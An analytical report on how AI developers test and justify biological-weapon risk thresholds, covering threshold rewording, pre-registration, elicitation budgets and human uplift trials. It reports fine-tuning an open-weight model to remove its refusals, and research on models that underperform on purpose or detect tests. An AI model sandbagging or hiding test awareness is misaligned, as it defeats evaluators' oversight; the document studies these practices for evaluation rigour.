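But the company described the change in two ways. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the change "revises" the threshold to track the threat more closely. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic called it "a clarification of the intent" and added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

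That is probably true of those arguments, which rested on weak original reasoning and poor judgement. It does not help with the reverse question, because a model that cannot replace a specialist may still significantly help a team of experts. The new wording is stricter about the kind of help but counts smaller disasters than the old wording did, so a reader cannot assume that every change made the threshold harder to reach.

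By August, Anthropic had written in its latest risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people and still not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the wording in force in February, that is very close to a positive finding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that replacing scarce experts is a sensible main scenario but worried about considering only that path.

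Anthropic made the change easy to trace by printing the old and new wordings side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card, but it did not give a verdict on Opus 4.8 under each. Reporting both verdicts for the first model after a rewording would take a developer one paragraph, and readers could see whether the finding had changed because of the model or the wording.

### Why Anthropic relies less on rule-out tests

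In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to name its tests in advance. In October 2024, it dropped this plan and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. The best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical.

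Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.1 still had a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" (ASL-4 was the next level of safeguards above the one then in force). In the later Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said readers should expect less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on its overall assessment of risk.

When it announced the new policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so low scores could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

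A developer can still commit to cut-offs in advance, even though a rule-out test stops working when models pass it. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic set the cut-offs for what it called notable capability at a score above 0.80 on each long virology task and the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. The model scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the tasks and about twice the expert average on the test. On the RNA task, Anthropic set one bar at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants and another at the best of them. Opus 4.8 cleared the 75th percentile in predicting how well sequences would work, but not in designing new ones.

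None of these cut-offs decided the CB-2 verdict. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below the threshold, so it ran no expert exercises or human trials on the new model. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the prediction part of the RNA task (0.786 to 0.768), though a lead that small probably means nothing. Anthropic had not stated how large a lead, or on how many tests, would have made it repeat the expert exercises.

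### The pull towards "not crossed"

A June 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong argued that thresholds like CB-2 favor the conclusion that a model has not crossed them. This account of the argument comes from a gentic.news summary, *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*. A developer needs evidence about the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. No company could ethically test the whole path, so a step will always be missing, and the developer can call any evidence it does have suggestive but insufficient.

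The May 2026 wording fits this description well, since it requires help through the entire process. A model that cannot help with one step therefore falls below the threshold. But a well-funded team might supply the missing step itself, in which case the finding would be correct but not very reassuring.

The post proposed keeping the high thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on things a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model and how often a human has to correct it. A company would commit in advance to the margin that triggers stronger protections, and past that point it would have to justify not applying them. Google DeepMind's framework already had similar "alert thresholds" in 2025, meant to go off before a model reached a dangerous level.

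Graders in Anthropic's crop disease exercise estimated how long the teams' plans would have taken without the model. A company using this measure could have announced beforehand that, say, 30 days saved would count as a warning.

The main difficulty with a trigger based on time saved is that models save people time on almost everything, so it could go off for every new release. This problem led Anthropic to reword CB-2. A company would have to tie the trigger to the few steps that hold weapon-makers back, and be willing to act on possible false alarms. Anthropic often adds protections without finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but under the present system it does so at its own discretion, and outsiders can't predict when it will.

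### What would have reversed the conclusion

McCaslin and colleagues use the term "falsification" conditions for the results that would have overturned a finding, and they ask developers whether they fixed these before testing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that no participant in its trial on catastrophic biological scenarios produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working alone with tools. This supported the finding that the model was below CB-2. A reader cannot judge how close this result came to the threshold without knowing whether one sound plan would have changed the finding, or whether half the participants would have had to produce one.

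A threshold set after the test is still useful for judging the next model. It proves much less about the current one, because the person setting it already knows the results and will naturally choose a level that the model did not reach.

Mowshowitz does not expect companies to keep to their thresholds. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even when the wording does not require it, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But he objects to losing the commitment itself. Companies in a rush to release will rationalise, so he wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing should not count. He would allow changes to thresholds, but with a much higher bar than now, especially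 when a particular release depends on the change.

### Registering the plan

Pre-registration gives outsiders some way to check that a developer set its thresholds in advance. Before looking at results, the developer files its plan where it cannot change it without others noticing.

A useful plan for a weapons-uplift test gives the exact wording of the threshold and the version of the model, or a rule for choosing among versions. It describes the questions or participants, the comparison group, and the time and computing available to each side. It names one main measure and explains how the study will handle refusals, broken runs and people who drop out, since these can cause disputes later. It also gives the rule-out score, the decision rule, and the smallest effect the study is large enough to detect.

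The developer submits the plan to a registry that records the date. Medical researchers use public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and a large 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices was registered before it began. A developer may have good reason to keep a weapons-related plan private, since details could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models. It can instead leave a sealed copy with an outside body and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who later sees the plan can recompute the code to check that the file hasn't been altered.

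A developer can change a registered plan if, for example, a model version is replaced or a test turns out to have an error. The developer adds a dated amendment that gives the reason and states whether anyone had seen results by then, and the original entry stays visible. The final report presents the planned analysis first and labels anything added later as exploratory.

Anthropic came close to this standard with the RNA task for Opus 4.8. It had found that two new measures separated its recent models better than its two old ones. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the old prediction measure, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on the new one (0.214 to -0.029), which looks only at the top 5% of sequences. Anthropic published both sets of scores, kept its existing thresholds on the old measures and set none for the new ones. A registry entry would have added a date and a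 record of who had seen what.

Anthropic's complaint that good tests change too fast is a reason to register a plan for each model shortly before testing, rather than one plan for years ahead. There is usually some time to do this. For example, Anthropic first made Mythos Preview available inside the company on February 24 and published the system card on April 7.

### The record in medicine

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

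ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers registered the later trials there but not the earlier ones. Registration forced them to name their main outcome in advance. About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main result had they not registered.

Because this compares two periods, other changes could explain part of the fall. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, which leaves a new drug less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other possible explanations, industry sponsorship and more frequent comparison with an active drug instead of a placebo, and found that neither accounted for the trend.

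Heart researchers generally hope to find a benefit. Registration took away some of their freedom to search for one, and null results became more common. A developer testing for weapons uplift usually hopes to find none, so it is tempted to choose the decisive test or change the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking harmless on any single test. Across five independent tests, the chance of at least one reassuring result is about 67%, and the developer could then treat that test as decisive. If registration works the same way here, it should make findings of uplift more common.

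Registration would do nothing about a weak test that the developer planned from the start. A company could register a trial with ten participants, one hour each and a clumsy prompt, follow the plan exactly, and report no uplift. The heart trials were large, so a null result from one of them was some evidence of no effect. An AI developer has little incentive to run a trial that size, so its plan has to state the smallest effect the study could detect. A reader who sees that figure before the result can object while there is still time to add participants.

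### Tests that go missing

Registration also lets readers notice when tests go unreported. If a developer lists ten studies beforehand and reports seven, readers can ask about the other three. McCaslin and colleagues describe selective reporting by developers, some of whom have given results only for versions of a model with the safeguards switched on. In ordinary benchmarking, companies have tested many variants of a model to get the best score, or compared their models with competitors' outdated results. McCaslin and colleagues think similar problems could spread to safety testing.

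A company could make a model look safer than it is by reporting only the lowest score on a danger test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests on several versions from different points in training and reported the highest score for each test. That is the cautious choice if the company ran every version through every test. A full list of runs, including those that crashed or that the testers abandoned, would let readers confirm that it did.

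Readers also need to know about disagreement inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers an unusual example, though it concerns the risk of misaligned models, not weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The published review disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. For a threshold as dependent on judgement as CB-2, a developer could report how many of those consulted disagreed with the verdict and their main reason, without naming anyone.

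Disagreements and mistakes take time to surface. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The August review took 24 minutes. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and said that two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway. A developer could set a minimum number of days for interpreting results in its registered plan, so that late testing would delay the release instead of shortening the interpretation.

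## Elicitation: how hard the testers tried

A developer can register its plan, keep to its thresholds and still reach the wrong conclusion because its testers wrote a poor prompt, stopped too early or withheld a tool that an attacker would have used. If a model solves a hard virology problem without guessing the answer or finding it online, it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Negative findings are based mostly on failures, so they depend on elicitation much more than positive findings do.

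Good elicitation can improve a model's results about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training, according to research cited by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers can prompt a model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have it write several answers and choose the best. They can put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or a way to work in several steps. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

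Elicitation is a young field and partly a craft. When METR (2024) advised testers to do at least basic fine-tuning and to give models a command line, it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". AISI standardised its practice in 2025 because methods were inconsistent and transferred badly from one model or task to another. Its researchers now run a pilot study first, look for obvious failures they can fix, and record both the techniques that helped and those that did not. AISI keeps these records so that colleagues do not repeat the work, but they would also be useful to outsiders, because a list of failed techniques is some of the best evidence of how hard the testers tried.

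How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker they are standing in for. A state laboratory can build a team of cooperating agents, which is beyond a student with a chatbot subscription. AISI uses elicitation experiments to work out what different kinds of attacker could get from a model. A developer claiming that its model gives novices no uplift can therefore justify simpler elicitation than one making the same claim about well-funded experts. In either case, the developer has to state which attacker its testers represented.

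### What the developer should write down

Six of the 28 STREAM criteria cover how the testers ran the model and what scores it got. Each has a minimum requirement and a full-credit requirement.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions tested, whether any was the released one, and whether it had full or reduced safeguards | If the released version was not among them, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
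| Safeguards | Which ones were active in each test, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try; how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation | The prompting, sampling strategy, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | All of these in detail, with the fine-tuning data, the limits on tokens and time, and the sampling settings |
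| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average or the best run | The figures in readable form, with the reason for choosing that summary |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | The number of runs |
| Variations | Results under other important conditions, or a statement that the testers tried none | Figures for each condition, or the reason for having none |

A developer can reach the minimum on every row without stating how many tokens the model had, how many times it ran or how many hours staff spent, all of which a reader needs to judge a low score. Full credit requires the tokens and the runs, but it requires staff time only for attempts to get round safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues do include total staff time in their example answer, where an imaginary company has six researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, or about 1,900 hours at 40 hours a week. A company that had spent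 far less time could omit the figure without losing credit.

Another of their invented examples shows why the results under each variation matter. A model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the company had set 60% as its rule-out score, the standard result would support a negative finding, but the highest result would not. Publishing only the 47.3% would be accurate but would mislead readers.

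Testers usually make many attempts before reaching their final set-up, and outsiders rarely see the earlier ones. Government bodies have begun to ask for a record of them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that testers document each change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also record the model's reasoning effort (a setting for how long it thinks before answering), whether safeguards were on, and which settings they tried and discarded.

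NAAIMES also recommends keeping the questions used for tuning prompts separate from those used for the final score, typically with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning. It calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. For a negative finding, though, the mistake is fairly harmless, because testers who tune their prompts on the final questions tend to get too high a score. A model that still falls below the rule-out score has passed a stricter test than they intended. Splitting a small test can do more damage, since a developer that reserves 25 of its 33 private questions for tuning has only eight left to support its conclusion.

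### Counting the tries

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task each time it tries. Testers who run it ten times have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and they may well then report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who runs it 100 times has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). Readers can therefore conclude little from a reported failure unless the developer also gives the number of tries.

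This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and often they are not. A model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. An average score doesn't show whether this is happening. A model that scores 2% on a test of 100 tasks might have a 2% chance on each one, or it might solve two of them every time and the other 98 never. Extra tries would greatly improve its results in the first case but would not change them in the second. A developer can distinguish the two cases by running each task several times and publishing the success rate for each task.

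The attacker also has to recognise which try succeeded. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, estimated that one model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. The team thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries in private, for example when searching public code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attacks would probably deter anyone who hoped to go unnoticed.

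A user can check an answer to a hacking puzzle by trying the attack, but a wrong answer about a laboratory procedure can look as good as the right one, and the user may find out only by doing the experiment. If one answer in 50 is correct and looks no different from the rest, a user with 100 answers may have to run up to 100 experiments. For biology, then, the 87% is the chance that at least one of the answers is correct, which overstates what the user gains. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that a low success rate per try gives little uplift. But it would have to report the rate and the number of tries, and explain why a user could not sort the answers with another model or a simple test.

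### The same test in two formats

A test's answer format can also hide an ability or an improvement. In spring 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a single-answer multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at practical virology.

SecureBio, which helped develop the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer without being told how many there are. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on that version. With five options, guessing the full set of correct answers succeeds only about 3% of the time because there are 31 possible combinations, compared with 20% for guessing a single answer.

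Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score any model could get on the easier version. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which could account for some of the change. The nine-point improvement did not appear in the easier format.

The format also distorts comparisons with people, because the experts' average of 22% came from the harder version. On that version o3 scored about twice the experts' average, but using the 59% would put it at more than two and a half times. A developer that changes a test's format can avoid both errors by reporting both the old and new models' scores in the recommended format, even if it prefers another format for its own decision.

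### Scores that rise with the budget

Models that can use tools work through a task in many steps, and each step uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use. A run that reaches the limit ends and counts as a failure, even if the model was two steps from the answer.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much limits on compute matter by giving six leading models far larger budgets than testers normally allow on five difficult tests. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any submission was right.

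| Test | Subject | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit, in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
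| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed a lot between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Two of the gains were small because testers already allow generous budgets for software tasks. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the usual limit is tiny and a budget more than 600 times larger barely helped.

Part of the benefit came from feedback on whether answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points with this feedback after each submission and 8.3 points without it. An attacker rarely has an answer key, so the smaller gain is more realistic for questions of this kind.

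AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the argument to cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed as many as 50 million. A longer simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

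AISI concludes that testers should report a curve of scores at rising budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still climbing where the testers stopped, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer that wants to show its model falls below a rule-out score should therefore extend the budget until the curve flattens, or at least publish the curve so readers can see that it is still rising. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computing doesn't let a model complete new tasks.

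*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in every period of model releases it covers, scores rise more slowly as models use more tokens and level off past a certain number. Models trained with more computing power also did better at any token budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took roughly 25 times as much computing when running the model, so an attacker would need a lot of extra computing to turn a weak model into a strong one by letting it run longer.

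Nobody has published a comparable set of curves for weapons-related biology, and other tests have given mixed results. According to AISI, more computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model that advises on laboratory technique usually can't. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model vote on the answers to questions about laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten practical knowledge, and adding more copies did not improve the scores. A modest computing budget may be enough for question sets like these. Testers should expect the budget to matter for computational design tasks, which are closer to programming because the model can build a predictor and test it before answering.

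### One million tokens for Mythos 5.1

In Anthropic's RNA task, a computational design task of this kind, a model predicts how well sequences will work and designs new ones. Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos 5.1 a million tokens, two hours of tool use and access to a GPU, the type of chip that AI software runs on. It told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours.

Outside reviewers who broadly accepted Anthropic's CB-2 verdict thought that the token budget might have held the model back. A million tokens from the public version, Fable 5.1, cost $50, while the reviewers estimated that Anthropic's own scientists in this field earned $150 to $250 an hour. From these figures, they estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish scores at several budgets or justify the one it had chosen.

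The reviewers' figures give a larger gap. Two hours at $150 cost $300, six times the model's $50, and three hours at $250 cost $750, 15 times the model's cost. For the gap to be only twofold, the model's side would have to cost at least $150, and two hours of GPU time would not normally add $100. The reviewers may have assumed that some participants finished early, but they did not show how they reached their range.

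IntuitionLabs, a software firm for the life sciences, lists the price as $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. An agent reads a great deal because it rereads its earlier work at every step. If Anthropic counted all tokens towards the million, the real cost was below $50 and the gap was wider. If it counted only the tokens the model wrote, the model could process far more than a million in total. A developer should therefore state which tokens its limit covers.

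Money may also be the wrong measure. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, far more than anyone could read or write in three hours, so the model had the advantage in volume of work. Equal time limits also make the comparison with people simpler. Anthropic could say that its test is meant to measure whether the model beats a skilled person working for an afternoon, and that the limits suit that purpose.

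But a CB-2 finding has to hold for a well-resourced team, which would not switch the model off after $50. Matching the human participants' cost would take between 6 and 15 million tokens, which is trivial for such a team. AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person an hour typically takes an agent millions of tokens, at least in cybersecurity and software engineering. If the same holds for RNA design, a million tokens is too few for a task that people had two to three hours to do.

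Anthropic gives its models far more resources when it wants to show what they can do. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of high-end GPU time to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Even at $2 an hour, 12,500 hours would cost $25,000. The task and the models were different, so the comparison does not show that Mythos 5.1 would have done better on RNA with more resources, but it does show that Anthropic had the means to test this.

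The curve the reviewers requested, showing score against token budget, would settle most of this dispute. If Mythos 5.1 scored the same with 3 million and 10 million tokens as with 1 million, the dispute would be over and Anthropic would have stronger evidence for its finding. If the score kept rising, Anthropic would have to decide which token budget its thresholds apply to. The extra runs would cost a few hundred dollars each at list prices.

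### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Unlike prompts, tools and budgets, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen material. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

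The testers first gave gpt-oss further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used o3 to insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

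The team compared the result with those of three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), a version of o3 that did not refuse, and human experts where scores existed. On one test, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the same model beat the experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version could have reported a negative result that anyone able to remove the refusals could have overturned.

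The fine-tuned model still scored below the 54% expert benchmark on finding errors in procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio ran four more biology tests and found it about level with o3 overall and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a web browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and none of the other techniques the team tried added more than four points.

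OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI added that the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could already do.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same malicious training and so probably measured them as weaker than an attacker could make them. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence. It can show that gpt-oss was below High only if o3 was too, and OpenAI gave little explanation for its verdict on o3. Any error in that verdict would also affect the verdict on gpt-oss.

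Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they had fairly little training data, that their scaffolds were simple, and that more training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that their method could not. They warn that a series of open-weight releases, each adding only a little, could together reach a dangerous level.

Outsiders could check part of this. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned versions private and only outlined its training method, so nobody outside could repeat the exact experiment. But SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model directly. The released model is also public, so anyone with enough computing power can try to make it more dangerous than OpenAI did. A single success would weaken the finding, but a failure would be less informative because few outsiders have training systems as good as OpenAI's. Outsiders usually can't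 attempt this with a closed model, so the developer has to describe its own fine-tuning, including the data, in enough detail for readers to judge whether it was a serious attempt.

Fine-tuning can also expose a model that detects a test or underperforms on purpose. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, and fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover those abilities without the password. A developer should state what it checked for. NAAIMES cautions that a model may detect that it is in a test without mentioning it.

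### How long a finding lasts

A negative finding describes what testers could get from a model with the tools and budget they had at the time. Tools and techniques may keep improving for years, even if the model doesn't change. McCaslin and colleagues note that people very often find new ways to raise a model's performance after its release, even when the developer made a substantial effort to do so beforehand.

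Falling prices alone can raise the chance of success on a fixed budget. Mythos 5.1 cost up to $50 per million tokens in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a top standard rate of $40 for the model that followed in November. If a task takes a million tokens per try and the model succeeds 2% of the time, $1,000 buys 20 tries at the older price, for a 33% chance of at least one success. At the newer price it buys 25 tries, for a 40% chance, even if the newer model is no better at the task.

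For this reason, STREAM includes a forecast. At a minimum, the developer has to state how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as elicitation techniques and tools get better, and what that would mean for its risk. If the developer plans to release the weights, it must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. For full credit, it has to explain the prediction and tentatively estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold.

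A vague sentence about expected progress would probably meet the minimum, but the example that McCaslin and colleagues provide is much more useful. Their imaginary company expects users to make its model about 1.3 times better at most chemical and biological tasks within three to four months. It believes this would probably take the model over the next threshold, so it starts the stronger monitoring on the day of release.

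OpenAI and Anthropic both began including statements of this kind in 2025. Developers could base them on evidence they already have. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast capabilities, because many users may later get from a model what a skilled team can get today with great effort. A developer that has tested its model at ten times the usual budget knows roughly what the usual budget will buy once prices fall tenfold.

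A company that hosts its own model can also repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears, and add safeguards if the result changes. It could commit to doing so whenever, for example, a new technique raises the model's scores on harmless biology tasks by more than a stated amount. Such a commitment would do little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can run it today with the scaffolds and training methods of December 2026.

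## Human trials: participants, comparison groups and conditions

The result of a human uplift trial depends on the participants as well as the model. Participants who ask vague questions, give up after an hour or distrust correct answers will lower the score of the group with the model, even if the model could have done the whole task alone. The trial also needs a control group, and mistakes in setting it up can hide real uplift, just as these participant behaviors can.

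For STREAM's appendix on human trials, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them. Two papers go further. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked on such trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, assigns participants to groups at random. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapted rules from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines, which still need testing in practice.

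All three papers recommend that researchers define the population the participants represent, record participants' experience with AI, watch for cheating and acknowledge the trial's limits. They disagree about how to help participants use the model and, most of all, about how much to publish.

### Who takes part

A developer that reports on "novices" has to specify what expertise they lack. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had non-science backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, and the other 47 had science or technology backgrounds and could write Python code. Anthropic's recent trials used biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. A finding of no uplift would mean something different for each of these groups.

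A trial can miss uplift if its participants know so much that the control group does well without help, as happened in Anthropic's laboratory pilot, or so little that the task is too hard for them even with the model.

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial, so they use stand-ins. Some of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that organisations may resort to using their own employees or people with security clearance. Employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about weapons. Participants who work together may also help one another. The practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues mostly recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. A developer should therefore state how it found its participants and describe their education, laboratory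 experience and familiarity with AI.

The 16 trials that those practitioners discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Developers' own trials are often much smaller, so one or two people can change the result noticeably. In a control group of ten where nine people score 20, a tenth who scores 90 raises the average from 20 to 27. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to measure each person's skill beforehand and then balance the groups, so that the most skilled people do not all end up in the same group by chance.

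They also call for the number of people who enrolled, finished and entered the analysis. If the control participants who find the task hardest quit, the control group's average rises and the measured uplift shrinks. A report that gives only the final number in each group would not reveal these dropouts.

### A control group in a world full of AI

An "internet-only" control group can now get AI help without opening a chatbot, because search engines put AI-written answers above the links and AI has written many of the linked pages.

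Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. This is an easy and sensible fix, but it doesn't remove AI-written web pages. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to restrict which search engines and websites the control group can use. A developer should describe such restrictions precisely, because two trials with "internet-only" control groups could differ in whether the search results included AI summaries.

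An AI-free control group is not always the right comparison for marginal risk, because existing tools now include AI search. But if the control group gets last year's AI, each trial may show only a small gain while the gains across successive models add up to a large one. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer could run two control groups, one without AI and one with whatever the public can now use, and report both gaps. If it can run only one, the group without AI is the more cautious choice because it will usually show the larger gap.

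Participants in the control group can also cheat by using a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a similar model, that group's success rate rises to 30%, and the measured uplift falls from 40 points to 30.

The practitioners suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to cheating. In laboratory trials, participants can also interfere with one another by accident, for example by contaminating a shared workspace and ruining the next person's samples.

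Kelly and colleagues recommend that the main analysis keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even those who broke the rules. This is standard in medicine, where it stops researchers from dropping patients whose results don't suit them. But if the control group cheats, this analysis understates uplift. Kelly and colleagues also recommend a second estimate for people who followed the rules. A developer that finds no uplift should always publish this second estimate.

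### Time, pay and help with the tools

One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that system cards often leave out basic facts about a trial: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The time allowed can change the result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. On most of the tests, people with AI models kept improving, while those without hardly improved. A shorter trial would have found less uplift on those tests. A developer should report the time limit, the hours people in each group used, and the number of days they could spread the work over.

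Pay affects how hard people try. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a fair hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated. But Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for the written tests and $50 an hour for the coding tasks. They thought most participants in the written tests had little reason to cheat because they earned no bonuses. These participants also had less reason to persist with a hard question, so it is useful that the researchers published the pay.

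A model will seem less helpful if people don't know how to use it. Participants may not realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in safety tests should get some training in AI tools or already be familiar with them. They also wanted the chat interface to be pleasant and easy to use, since people will otherwise use the model less.

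Kelly and colleagues worry more about giving training and a better interface only to the group with the model, because then nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. They would give the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off. The two positions are compatible if both groups get the same training and a similar interface, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups. For a negative finding, inadequate training is the bigger worry, because it makes the model look less useful than it would be to someone who has had months to learn to use it.

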